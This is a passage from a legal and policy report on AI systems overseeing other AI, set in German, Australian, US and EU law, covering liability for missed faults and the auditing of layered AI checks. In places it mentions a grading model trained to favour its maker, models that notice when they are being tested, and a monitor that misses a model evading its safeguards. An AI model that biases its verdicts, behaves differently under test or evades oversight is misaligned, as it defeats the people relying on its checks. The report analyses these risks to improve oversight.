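| Orders the company to fix or withdraw the software | Yes, for example by drafting the order | Generally no, unless a law specifically allows it |

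### Germany allows machine decisions where there is nothing to weigh

Even though the AI Act is silent, national administrative law may require a specific legal basis before an authority can automate its decisions. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is the freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether a legal term applies, which courts review only to a limited extent.

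Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain in *Germany* (2026) that the legislators wanted to confine full automation to cases that computers can handle easily and courts can review in full. They also wanted the legislature, not the administration, to select the procedures. The few uses so far include motor vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which funds public television and radio. A separate provision requires authorities to consider relevant facts that the people concerned provide and that the automated process would miss.

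A German authority could hardly use section 35a to order the withdrawal of AI software. Regulation 2019/1020 requires "appropriate and proportionate" corrective action within a period that the authority specifies. The authority therefore has to choose between measures such as a warning, a repair and a recall, and section 35a excludes such choices. Even in the simplest case, someone has to set the company's deadline.

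The main objection to section 35a is that whether an authority has discretion is a poor test of whether a computer can make the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". Courts can fully review whether one exists, so the authority may have no discretion in the legal sense, but the question still requires judgement that algorithms can't supply. An authority may also formally have discretion when only one outcome is lawful in practice, and some scholars think automation may be permissible in that case.

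German tax law instead lets the tax office issue an assessment automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A risk management system picks out unusual returns for officials to check, officials also check others at random, and taxpayers can ask for a person in a special section of the form. This is close to the triage in the CV example, with a random sample and a right to ask for human review. But the criteria for selecting unusual returns are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what the system misses.

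Bavaria's 2022 digital law is looser still. It drops the restrictions in section 35a and instead requires regular checks that decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. Authorities that use fully automated procedures must also offer advice and hearings in person or by other non-digital means.

German law places few barriers on AI that only helps officials. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop exercising their discretion and simply adopt the AI's recommendations. Section 35a doesn't solve this problem, because the procedure is formally not fully automated if an official approves the recommendations, even 200 of them in one morning.

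A breach of section 35a usually makes a decision unlawful rather than void (without legal effect), and a court may disregard the breach if it is only a procedural error. The decision is more vulnerable if the machine exercised discretion, because it then also has a substantive defect and could be void. A company would therefore have good reason to ask how the authority reached its decision.

Austria may go further. A draft law on its Parliament's website would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and in administrative penal procedure, which covers offences that authorities punish directly.

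### Australia and the need for a mental process

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, raises the question of whether something a computer produces is a decision at all. A taxpayer had asked the tax office to waive the interest on his late tax and agree to a payment arrangement. In December 2014 he received a letter accepting a lump sum by 30 January 2015. An officer had entered details into a computer template, which generated the letter. The taxpayer understood it to mean he owed no more interest, but the tax office later said it had never decided to waive the interest.

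The tax office won by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, and according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority accepted that it would naturally read as an agreement to settle the whole debt. But the officer hadn't deliberated on the request to waive the interest when the letter went out, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a decision is not a decision*, so under the majority's test there was no decision.

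The reasoning makes sense where Parliament has entrusted a choice to an official, because a typing error shouldn't count as the official's choice. But the taxpayer couldn't know what the officer had or hadn't thought. According to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, the majority gave this uncertainty less weight because it thought a similar data entry error was unlikely. That assumption looks weaker if authorities send thousands of AI-generated letters. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to keep up with technology, since machines can now do some or all of the deciding.

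In the CV example, the majority's test could hurt either side, even though it appears to protect human judgement. If the authority's AI sent the software company a letter clearing its product, the authority might later disown the letter because no official had considered the matter, and so escape responsibility for what its AI did. If the AI sent an order to withdraw the product, the company might argue that nobody had made an order.

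Australian legislation can avoid this by explicitly authorising automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, treats express legislative authority as necessary whenever a system makes an administrative decision under legislation. It also warns that a system could make many inaccurate decisions in a short time. The Office's fuller guidance (2026) advises agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before automating discretion or evaluative judgement, and covers naming a human decision maker for administrative law purposes.

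The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025) gives examples of evaluative judgements, including whether a person is fit and proper, whether they have appropriate qualifications and whether something is in the public interest. Parliamentary committees check whether automating such decisions would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration. Whether people can oversee an AI system "effectively" seems to be an evaluative judgement too.

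The subject is sensitive in Australia because of Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts that a Royal Commission found unlawful in 2023. When Kate Chaney MP introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026, she complained that the general legal framework the commission had recommended still didn't exist (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (iTnews) reports that the government has asked the Attorney-General to develop one for federal agencies. *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* (Barlow) reports that a bill on disability support would let machines exercise discretion and even form a required state of mind. The law would then treat the computer as if it had made up its mind, which would overcome the problem in *Pintarich*.

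### The American case for delegation

In their influential paper *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that US agencies could use machine learning widely, even for some decisions that officials make now, without breaking established constitutional and administrative law.

One possible obstacle is the rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when delegating power to it. Coglianese and Lehr replied that a machine-learning system needs a precisely stated goal to work. If officials choose that goal and state it mathematically, the algorithm is closer to a measuring instrument than to a new holder of public power. An agency might tell a system to select the factories where an inspection is most likely to find a serious safety violation.

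They made a similar argument about fair procedure. US courts weigh the interest at stake for the person, the risk of a mistake and the burden of further safeguards. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials could do well by that standard. An agency could give reasons by disclosing the system's goal, data and test results, even if nobody could explain in ordinary language why the system reached a particular result.

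The argument fits a large language model less well. During training, the developer sets the goal that shapes the model, rewarding it for predicting text and for producing answers that people or other models approve of. An official who asks the model whether a hiring tool complies with the law adds only written instructions, which the model may interpret unexpectedly. Officials also have no obvious formula for effective human oversight that they could give the system instead.

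Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo raised a broader objection in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). US law tolerates agencies' wide powers largely because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. If officials pass their work to software they don't understand, they undermine the reason for giving agencies those powers. This seems particularly damaging for a regulator of AI, which needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a tool is wrong.

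Selecting factories for inspection is still a good use of the approach Coglianese and Lehr defend. The goal is measurable, inspectors find out whether the system was right, and the selection alone imposes no penalty. Deciding which AI products to test first would be a similar task.

### What regulators already do

Financial regulators have used "supervisory technology" for years. In its 2023 report, the Cambridge SupTech Lab found that 59% of the financial authorities it surveyed used at least one such application, up from 54% a year earlier. The figure includes ordinary data tools, so the share using AI was lower.

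The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has a tool called Heimdall that reads questionnaires about people nominated to run banks and flags possible problems. Supervisors then assess whether the person is fit and proper. This division of work matches the Australian guidance well because it leaves the evaluative judgement to people.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices that contain AI, also uses AI in its own work. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language-model assistant that helps staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and identify priorities for inspection. The next month, CNN reported complaints from employees that Elsa invented studies. In December 2025 the agency reported that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa voluntarily, and it began offering them AI agents for longer tasks. The 70% figure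 doesn't measure how often staff caught Elsa's mistakes.

The UK's AI Security Institute has gone further in automating tests of AI itself, although it's a government research body and can't order companies to change their products. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations in which one language model can mark another's answers. The AI Office might do something similar under Article 92, but its findings could lead to a fine, while a low mark from the institute has no legal consequence.

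The AI Office has published more about how it will obtain access to models than about using AI to assess them. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance worth about €9 million, covering tests for dangerous capabilities and software for evaluating AI agents. The July 2026 implementing regulation set the conditions for outside experts. Neither the call for bids nor the regulation establishes how officials should treat an AI judge's verdict.

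### When the tool comes from a supervised company

The AI Office supervises the providers of almost every leading model it might use as a judge, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to every provider that offers one in the EU. A national authority has a similar problem if it checks hiring software using a model from the same company that supplies the software's underlying model.

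A mild example already exists. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which AI models question and grade another model. Anthropic reported that the UK institute had used an early version to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. That doesn't show that the tests were lenient. Anthropic published Petri's code, so others can inspect it, which they couldn't do with a proprietary model's training. But a regulator that imposed fines or cleared a product based on such tests would have to defend this arrangement in court.

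The results could be biased even if the company didn't cheat. Kim and colleagues found that models are especially prone to overrate weaker models from the same company. Deliberate bias would be harder to rule out, because a company could train its model to grade the company's products slightly more leniently, and the authority would see only a few more passes than it should.

An authority that buys the tool as an ordinary customer also faces other risks. Its questions could reveal to the company what it is investigating, and the company could change the model halfway through an investigation or withdraw access to it. The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access to a model under evaluation, but that rule doesn't expressly cover a model the Commission uses to carry out the evaluation.

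Before appointing a human expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. Someone who had recently worked for the provider would face questions about their independence. A model that the provider built has a much closer connection to it, but these criteria apply only to experts. National authorities have a general duty under Article 70 to act independently, impartially and without bias, which might fill the gap.

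Using a rival's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although the rival might benefit if the tool were too harsh. It would help less with shared mistakes, which Hossain and colleagues found to be common even between different companies' leading models. Running an open-weight model on the authority's own servers would keep its questions private and prevent unexpected updates, but the authority would still have to trust how someone else had trained the model.

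The authority can test for favouritism before relying on a tool. It could insert 500 known faults into outputs from the toolmaker's products and 500 comparable faults into outputs from competitors' products. If the tool caught 90% of the faults in the competitors' outputs and only 80% of those in its maker's, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The authority would have to hide which company each output came from and repeat the test after every update. Because newer models often reason about whether they are being tested, the authority should also have people check a random sample of the real cases that the tool cleared.

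## Who answers when an AI overseer misses a fault?

When an overseeing AI misses a fault, the organisations that supplied and used it are legally responsible. The AI Act gives the software company and the employer separate duties, so an authority can find both at fault for the same rejected job application. Compensation is harder to get. The EU's new product liability rules cover injuries and damaged property but not lost jobs, so rejected applicants have to rely on other laws.

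Suppose the screening software doesn't recognise certain foreign diplomas and rejects 400 qualified applicants over three months. The overseeing AI doesn't recognise the diplomas either, so it flags none of these rejections. The recruiters carefully review the flagged cases every day but never see any of the 400. Blame could fall on the software company, the supplier of the overseeing AI, the employer or the recruiters. The AI can't be sued, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing.

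### What the AI Act required of each

Once the high-risk duties apply, the software company is responsible for its design. Rejecting a good applicant doesn't in itself breach Article 14, because people can oversee a system that makes mistakes. But if the company knew that its software handled foreign diplomas poorly and didn't tell the employer, the recruiters had no way to understand that limitation. The company may also have breached the Act's requirements on accuracy and training data.

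The employer had its own duties under Article 26. Naming three recruiters on a form wouldn't satisfy those duties if the recruiters had neither the time nor the permission to open unflagged files. The employer would also fall short if nobody monitored the system, because a sudden fall in interviews for applicants with foreign diplomas might have revealed the fault within weeks.

One organisation's breach doesn't excuse the other's. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The recruiters don't face these fines, because the duty to assign oversight falls on the employer. The 400 applicants can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

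### When the employer becomes a provider

The supplier's duties depend on how the employer obtained the overseeing AI. Article 25 sets out the rules, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page reproduces them with the Omnibus's changes. A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

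Adding an overseeing AI could count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the software company designed its product so that a recruiter approves every rejection, and the employer adds an AI that lets most rejections take effect without a recruiter seeing them. That changes how people oversee the system, so it may well affect compliance with Article 14. If it does, the employer would replace the software company as provider of the modified system and could take on the software company's duties as well as its own, even if it added the AI as a precaution.

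The software company would still have to help. Under the amended Article 25, it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, give targeted access for testing, and disclose known limitations and failure modes, including the diploma problem if it knew about it.

The table applies Article 25 to four ways of obtaining the overseeing AI. The entries are inferences, and the second is the least certain.

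| How the employer gets the overseeing AI | Who is probably its provider | Who owes information to that provider |
|---|---|---|
| It comes with the screening software | The software company | The AI's supplier, under a written agreement |
| The employer buys a tool sold for checking hiring software | The tool's supplier, unless adding the tool substantially modifies the screening system | The supplier's own component suppliers |
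| The employer instructs a general-purpose chatbot to check rejections | The employer | The chatbot's original provider, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| The employer builds the tool itself | The employer | The suppliers of its components, under written agreements |

The chatbot is the riskiest choice for the employer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, also thinks using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would probably make the deployer a provider. If the chatbot's maker had clearly excluded such uses, the employer would have all of a provider's duties but no right to the maker's documentation.

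### What suppliers must agree in writing

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The employer isn't a party to these agreements unless it has become a provider, so it relies on the instructions for use and its own contracts.

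The overseeing AI may run on a model from a third company that doesn't know the employer or the software company. Article 25(4), read literally, seems to require the software company to reach an agreement with that model's developer too. Schnurr considers this unworkable in long supply chains and proposes that each company deal only with its direct suppliers, which would then get what they need from their own. He would also limit requests to information needed to meet a specific legal duty, but allow broader requests where a component has more influence on the system's risks. An overseeing AI that determines which rejections people see has a lot of influence, so the software company could fairly ask how often it misses faults on each type of CV.

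This is a proposal for how to apply the law, and it would suit large suppliers. The think tank that published the paper acknowledges support for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, but says they are not responsible for the contents. The proposal also leaves a gap in testing. The 400 rejections went unnoticed because both AIs had the same weakness, which neither supplier could discover by testing its own product alone. Somebody has to test the two together, and the employer is the obvious candidate if it combined them.

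### Why the product liability rules miss the applicants

The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that cutoff one day earlier.

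The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, so both the screening software and the overseeing AI would be products. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

But the directive compensates only for death or personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. According to its recitals, purely economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability, so an applicant who lost a salary because of the software has no claim under these rules.

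A rejected job applicant has one narrow route to compensation, which is to claim for personal injury. This includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, and compensation extends to the material losses that follow. An applicant who developed depression after repeated wrongful rejections could argue that this was an injury. She would still have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test that seems ill-suited to a tool that reads CVs.

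### If the missed fault breaks someone's arm

The directive works much better for the lift discussed earlier, in which an AI monitors the light beam that keeps the doors from closing on passengers. Suppose the beam fails, the AI doesn't detect the failure, and the doors break a passenger's arm. She can claim from the lift manufacturer, and also from the AI's supplier if a defect in its component made the lift defective. If both are liable and her losses come to €30,000, she can recover the full amount from either one. If the manufacturer pays, it can seek a share from the supplier.

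An overseeing AI's failure to flag a fault can itself be evidence that the AI is defective. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and an overseeing AI that watches for danger fits the same description. A single miss wouldn't automatically make the AI defective, because the test is what safety the public is entitled to expect. But a warning in the manual that the AI misses one fault in ten wouldn't be enough to excuse it, since warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

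Responsibility can also shift between the companies. The supplier could escape liability if the defect arose because the lift manufacturer had told it to save on call-outs by making the AI less sensitive. If the building's owner had bought the AI separately and connected it without the lift manufacturer's consent, the passenger would have to claim against the supplier for defects in the AI. The directive does not apply to the owner unless the owner built the AI for itself or substantially modified the lift.

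If a maintenance technician ignored an earlier alert, the manufacturer's liability to the passenger stays the same, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. The manufacturer may still try to recover money from the technician's employer under national law.

The passenger also gets help proving her claim. Once it is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if that is proportionate. The court must presume a defect if they don't comply, or if she shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing log that the law required can count as such a breach. From August 2028, a lift AI that people couldn't effectively oversee might also count as one, under Article 14. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult,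 she need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused her harm. The companies can rebut all these presumptions.

### What is left for the applicants

The applicants' best claim may be for discrimination. Rejecting foreign diplomas by mistake is likely to disadvantage people of particular ethnic origins. Under EU equality law, once applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for discrimination can't depend on fault, so blaming the overseeing AI would do little to help the employer. If the software had instead failed on two-column CVs, the applicants would probably have no discrimination claim.

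Data protection law may also help. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and people can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach. No person took part in the 400 rejections. Wilson and colleagues observe that human involvement can take a decision outside some of these protections. The applicants might therefore have been worse off legally if a recruiter had glanced at each file, although a glance may not count as real involvement.

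Everything else depends on national law, under which claimants generally have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. The AI Liability Directive would have made this easier by allowing courts to request evidence from AI providers and to presume causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The Commission proposed it in September 2022 and announced its likely withdrawal in February 2025, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*,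 2025).

Wilson and colleagues cite the criticism that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to add a human role in name only.

The argument has since resumed. In Jahangir's (2026) interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, described several members of the European Parliament pointing to legal gaps after recent incidents with AI agents. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of such agents. The Act may be enough to prevent harm, but it does not provide compensation for people who are harmed.

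The 400 would have difficulty proving causation. They might argue that a careful employer would have had recruiters read a random 200 of the 9,712 outputs the overseeing AI passes each day. But any one applicant's file would have had only about a 2% chance of being in that sample, so the first person rejected can't show that sampling would have prevented her rejection. Someone rejected in the third month has a better argument. Ten faulty outputs passed each day, so the daily samples would have had about an 88% chance of including at least one within ten working days. If a recruiter had then recognised the fault and traced its cause, the employer could have prevented the later rejections.

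Each applicant would also have to show what she lost. If ten equally qualified people are wrongly rejected for one job, none can prove that she would probably have got it. French and English courts can award compensation for a lost chance, which might give each applicant a tenth of the job's value. German law generally doesn't recognise such claims outside special rules such as those on discrimination.

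### Is a good overseeing AI evidence of care?

A court applying fault law would ask what precautions a reasonable employer would have taken. Using a good overseeing AI counts in the employer's favour, because it catches most faults far more cheaply than recruiters could. Courts might even come to see failing to use one as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tug owners didn't supply radios either.

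In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission similarly proposed that someone who uses AI in place of a human assistant should be as liable for the AI as they would be for the assistant. Courts would judge the AI's performance by the standard for people until AI performed better than people, and then by comparable technology. Results would still differ across Europe, because German law can excuse an employer that chose and supervised its assistant carefully, while French law holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs even if they took such care. Courts have not yet settled whether an overseeing AI counts as an assistant.

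Buying the tool can also be evidence that an employer gave up its own responsibility for checking. An employer that accepted the supplier's 90% figure and never looked at what the AI let through has mainly saved money. If it had tested both AIs on CVs with foreign diplomas, read samples of the passed cases and investigated complaints, it would have a reasonable defence even if some faults still got through. The quality of the AI matters less than whether the employer knew the AI's weaknesses. Even a successful defence under fault law wouldn't excuse a failure to assign human oversight under Article 26.

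Courts will find it easier to see whether an employer followed a procedure than whether its people could catch mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, makes this point about Article 14, arguing that outsiders can check that someone was assigned and trained, but that such records are a poor proxy for the ability to override the system. It cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee ligament injuries from scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

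The paper proposes that the provider promise to pay the client if oversight fails. Suppose a failure costs the client *v*, and the client can prove it with probability *θ*. To make up for the loss on average, the payment must be at least *v*/*θ*. If a failure costs €10,000 and the client can prove it 80% of the time, the minimum payment is €12,500. A checker that runs on the same underlying model as the system it checks will miss more failures and leave less proof. If *θ* fell to 60%, the minimum payment would rise to about €16,700.

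Courts may refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss. According to the paper, US courts will probably allow only compensation, while English courts can allow more where the clause protects a legitimate interest. Its author knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight skills as such an interest. The promise is also worthless if the provider can't pay, and some insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

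### The recruiter as a crumple zone

The recruiters may get the blame even if the law holds someone else responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

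A more recent case fits her account only partly. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. US accident investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Unlike the recruiters, who had nothing in front of them to notice, the driver could have looked up and braked.

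Wilson and colleagues suggest examining what people in such positions can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. The recruiters fail the first test in all 400 cases. They may also have little standing in the company. McClune describes senior staff who came back as contractors to supervise the AI software that had replaced them. A contractor who keeps reopening files may worry about getting another contract.

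The reply to Elish is that naming a responsible person makes that person more careful. Without one, everyone can assume that somebody else is checking. Some experimental evidence supports this. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students doing a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. British financial regulation is based on a similar idea. Since 2016, banks have had to assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise those who don't take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area.

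This reply doesn't refute Elish's point, because the students had other instruments to check the automation against. Accountability can make recruiters examine the files they receive more carefully, but it can't make them notice files they never receive. The sensible person to name as accountable is the manager who chose the overseeing AI, set its threshold for flagging cases and decided how many unflagged cases recruiters would read. That manager could have prevented the 400 rejections from going unnoticed.

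### Four responsibilities at AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach with companies that develop the most capable models. The code is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, the large-scale harms that such models could cause. Under Measure 8.1, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, companies allocate four responsibilities for managing those risks. Companies that use the allocation in the second column below can presume that they comply. The last two columns are inferences about AI's possible role.

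| Responsibility | Who holds it | What AI could do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk management | A board committee or another independent body | Summarise reports and point out contradictions | Question executives and demand changes |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products, with managers below them | Test models and watch for incidents | Accept a risk, delay a release or withdraw a model |
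| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Carry out much of the risk assessment and track safety measures | Challenge the executives who own the risks |
| Assurance that the arrangements are adequate | For example, a head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Search records and repeat tests | Form an opinion and stand behind it |

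This resembles the "three lines of defence" model used in finance and aviation, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposed for AI companies. In this model, the people who take risks manage them, a second group monitors the first, auditors check both, and the board oversees all three.

The Code doesn't expressly require natural persons in every role, but its wording makes it unlikely that an AI could hold any of them. Three of the responsibilities go to a company's governing bodies or their members, and national law determines who can sit on those bodies. German stock corporations, for instance, can appoint only natural persons to them. The Code calls the holder of the assurance role an "individual" and defines independent outsiders as natural or legal persons. An AI therefore couldn't be the auditor, though an audit firm could use one.

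AI can still do much of the oversight work. Measure 8.2 requires companies to provide the people responsible with staff, money, access to information and computing power, and those people could use the computing power to run AI monitors. But the Code also lists AI models among possible insider threats, so a company would have to consider whether its AI monitor might undermine the monitoring.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, analyses how to interpret these commitments. It focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

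Suppose a developer uses an AI to monitor its newest model, and the monitor misses signs that the model is evading its safeguards. Under the Code's standard allocation, the head of research answers for managing the risk, and the chief risk officer answers for monitoring how well that was done. The head of audit would have to explain why nobody had found the monitor's weakness, and the board committee would have to explain why it had accepted the arrangement. The Code keeps the chief risk officer separate from research so that they have different incentives. Much of that separation would be lost in practice if the research team also built the monitor from the same model it is meant to watch.

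## How can layers of AI checks be audited?

An auditor can test layers of AI checks by planting known faults, examining the logs and having people read a random sample of the cases that every AI let through. Reading the sample takes the most work. In the CV example, people would have to read about 3,000 unflagged outputs and find no fault in any of them to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is faulty. Neither the AI Act nor the recent American commitments on outside auditors seem to deal with audits done with AI.

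An audit is meant to provide assurance, meaning evidence tested by someone other than its producer. A supplier's claim that its overseeing AI catches 90% of faults becomes assurance only after someone else has checked it.

### What the auditor would have to establish

Suppose the employer runs two overseeing AIs, one after the other, followed by recruiters. An auditor would have to confirm that each layer catches the faults it should, that the layers don't all miss the same ones, and that a recruiter can still step in.

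An auditor can use planted faults to measure how often each AI catches a fault and how often both miss the same one. The auditor gives both AIs 1,000 outputs that people have already confirmed are faulty. If each AI catches about 900, the 90% figure is right to within about two percentage points. The auditor then counts the faults that both missed. Both would miss about 10 if their errors were unrelated, but about 55 at the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, so the auditor could easily tell the two cases apart. The auditor can test recruiters in a similar way by mixing planted faults into their ordinary cases.

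A drill is the best way to find out whether people can step in. The auditor might ask a recruiter, without warning, to halt the system. The software produces about 21 outputs a minute over an eight-hour day, so if the recruiter takes ten minutes to find the right manager, another 200 or so will take effect. The auditor could also ask the recruiter to reinstate a rejected applicant, then check the next day whether the software has rejected the same person again.

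Planted faults test only for problems that someone has thought of. If nobody knew that the software misread certain foreign diplomas, nobody would plant that fault, and both AIs could pass the test while missing every real case of it.

### Checklists and live tests

The AI Act doesn't say how to test whether human oversight is effective. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two possible methods, a checklist and an empirical test. It offers arguments rather than results.

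A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether someone has made the overseer aware of automation bias. This method is inexpensive, and companies know it from other product rules. But an employer could tick every box while its recruiters caught no errors. It's also hard to know when the list is complete, because there is always another item to add, such as a limit on how long a recruiter may review files without a break.

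In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when they should and choose the right outputs to override. This measures what the Act is meant to achieve, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not hold in other workplaces. Langer and colleagues don't settle how often a company should repeat the test, for instance after each software update or change of staff.

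Some requirements are hard to check with either method. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so someone has to choose one before an auditor can count unfair rejections. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the company only has to justify it afterwards.

They suggest combining the methods, with an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. That seems to trust the checklist too much, since Google DeepMind's fact-checkers would have passed the item on awareness and still relied too heavily on the AI. Passing every item is a reason to run the empirical test as well. The draft European standard may eventually give auditors a common method, at least for automation bias.

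### What the logs would have to show

Live tests cover a few days of the year, and the auditor depends on logs for the rest. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record these logs automatically. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the systems must be able to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for their monitoring.

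The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* page notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 12 sets a minimum that includes the input data for each match but not for searches that found no match. A hiring tool that followed the same pattern would log the 288 flagged outputs each day and keep no record of the other 9,712.

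An auditor could do little with such a log. A missing entry might mean that the overseeing AI read the CV and found nothing wrong, or that it crashed before opening the file. The auditor also couldn't draw a random sample of passed cases without a complete list of them. The log therefore has to record each decision not to flag as an event. Article 12 doesn't say this, but it follows from the purpose of monitoring, since most of the harm an overseeing AI does comes from faults it doesn't flag.

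For each output, a useful entry would include:

- the output and the text of the CV as the overseeing AI received it;
- the version of the model, its instructions and the threshold for flagging;
- the result, including "not flagged", with any score or reason the AI gave;
- when the output took effect, and which recruiter had the authority to stop it before then.

The last item matters because of an argument in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026). Janssen asks when a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no legal question about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. The record must contain labels that connect the events to the legal category, as well as the relation between events on which the answer depends. An ordinary log might show that a rejection went out at 10:04:07 and that the software had permission to send it, but not whether anyone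 with authority had time to stop it.

Suppose the fuller log shows that the overseeing AI passed the rejection at 10:04:05. Nobody could have intervened in two seconds, even if the employer had assigned three well-trained recruiters. If the log instead shows a 48-hour hold and a recruiter on duty with the power to reverse the result, it can support a finding that someone could have intervened.

Put this way, the argument is close to a truism, because no one can learn from a record what it doesn't contain. It is still a good way to test a product's logs before buying the product. Janssen also says that passing the test isn't enough. A log can have all the right fields and be false, or it can accurately record a recruiter who had the power to intervene but didn't know when to use it. The argument doesn't cover questions about patterns across many cases, such as discrimination. Janssen plans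 to give panels of experts three kinds of record and compare their answers, but the July 2026 report has no results yet.

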